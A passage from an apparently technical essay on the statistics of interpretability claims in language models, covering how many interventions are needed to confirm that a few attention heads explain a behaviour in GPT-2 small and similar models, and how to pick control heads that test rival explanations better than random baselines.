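| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 72,728 |
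| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 656 |

The three heads in GPT-2 small are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, all S-inhibition heads. They are enough to redirect the answer, but they aren't the whole mechanism, since they rely on earlier heads to find the repeated name and on later ones to output the other name. He and colleagues tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair, so no smaller set passes 90% for these prompts.

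GPT-2 small needs so many interventions because its success rate of 90.5% barely exceeds the threshold. For a success rate $\mu$ and a threshold $\tau$, the distance is

$$D^*=\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}.$$

With $\mu=0.905$ and $\tau=0.90$, this is about 0.00014, so at an error rate of 5% the minimum is roughly 21,000 interventions. He and colleagues' procedure took a median of about 94,000. For a threshold of 85%, the minimum would fall to about 225. Claiming that "three heads succeed at least 85% of the time" would be nearly as informative and would require about a hundredth as many interventions.

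Researchers usually estimate the score on a fixed batch of prompts and report whether it passes the threshold. In the six models, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed this test 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

All six models get about 99% or more of the prompts right, but they need different numbers of heads. GPT-2 small was trained with a different recipe from the other five, which may explain some of the difference between it and them. But even among those five, which share a recipe, three need two heads and two need three at a 95% threshold. Statistical certainty about GPT-2 small therefore doesn't extend to another model with the same architecture and behaviour.

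The theory also explains why more permutations can't settle some questions about a shuffled-head experiment. "Shuffle within" might give the same average probability whether the QK matrices are interchangeable or a few heads are sufficient. If so, the information distance between these two explanations is zero for an experimenter who records only that average, and even a million permutations would not distinguish them. Recording the edited heads' attention as well could provide the missing evidence.

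### Is a random set of heads a serious rival?

The best argument for these baselines is that they rule out generic damage, the harm that the same edit would do to any heads, with little extra computation. Huang's controls needed no extra model runs. Drawing ten control sets instead of one kept Xu from greatly overstating the importance of the claimed heads in Pythia 1B, and Quirke's controls prevented a similar mistake about the clock-time questions.

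Researchers usually choose heads by their attention patterns or effects, so few believe the heads are a random selection, and some difference from random heads is expected. The serious alternative explanations are that the heads matter for every task, or that they support this task in a different way from the one claimed. A comparison with random heads provides little evidence about either.

Suppose five heads beat all 1,000 random sets on a copying task. They could be an ordinary set of heads, general-purpose heads that every task needs, or induction heads. The result has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if they are ordinary, and perhaps close to 1 if they are either of the other two. By Bayes' rule, it therefore shifts the odds strongly against "ordinary" but doesn't change the odds between "general-purpose" and "induction". Changing those odds requires a result that is more likely under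 one explanation than the other, such as how much removing the heads damages performance on ordinary text. Removing the five strongest induction heads barely affected the loss on ordinary text, which is good evidence against the general-purpose explanation for them. Huang's comparison with addition gave no such evidence for the other five heads.

The experimenter can also choose control heads to test a particular rival explanation. The QK matrices of previous-token heads are good candidates. Song and colleagues list five of these heads in layers 5 to 7 (5.2, 5.6, 6.0, 6.8 and 7.0), and eight of their ten induction heads are in the same layers. The previous-token matrices can therefore go into induction slots without changing layers, and they should make the edited heads attend sharply to a token other than the first. QK matrices from randomly chosen heads outside the induction set may instead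 leave a head attending mostly to the first token. If the previous-token matrices do much more damage than these, part of the harm comes from copying wrong tokens. Less damage would suggest that the previous-token matrices retain something useful for copying.

Duplicate-token heads are a closer comparison because they also find the earlier copy of the current token, though they attend to the copy itself and induction heads attend to the token after it. If the model still copies when QK matrices from heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 replace those of the induction heads, finding the repeated token is enough, and the claim that the model needs heads that look one position further is wrong. If copying fails, the experimenter still has to check that the moved matrices find the repeated token in their new layers. They may not, because they come from layers 0 and 3, where the token's identity makes up more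 of the residual stream.
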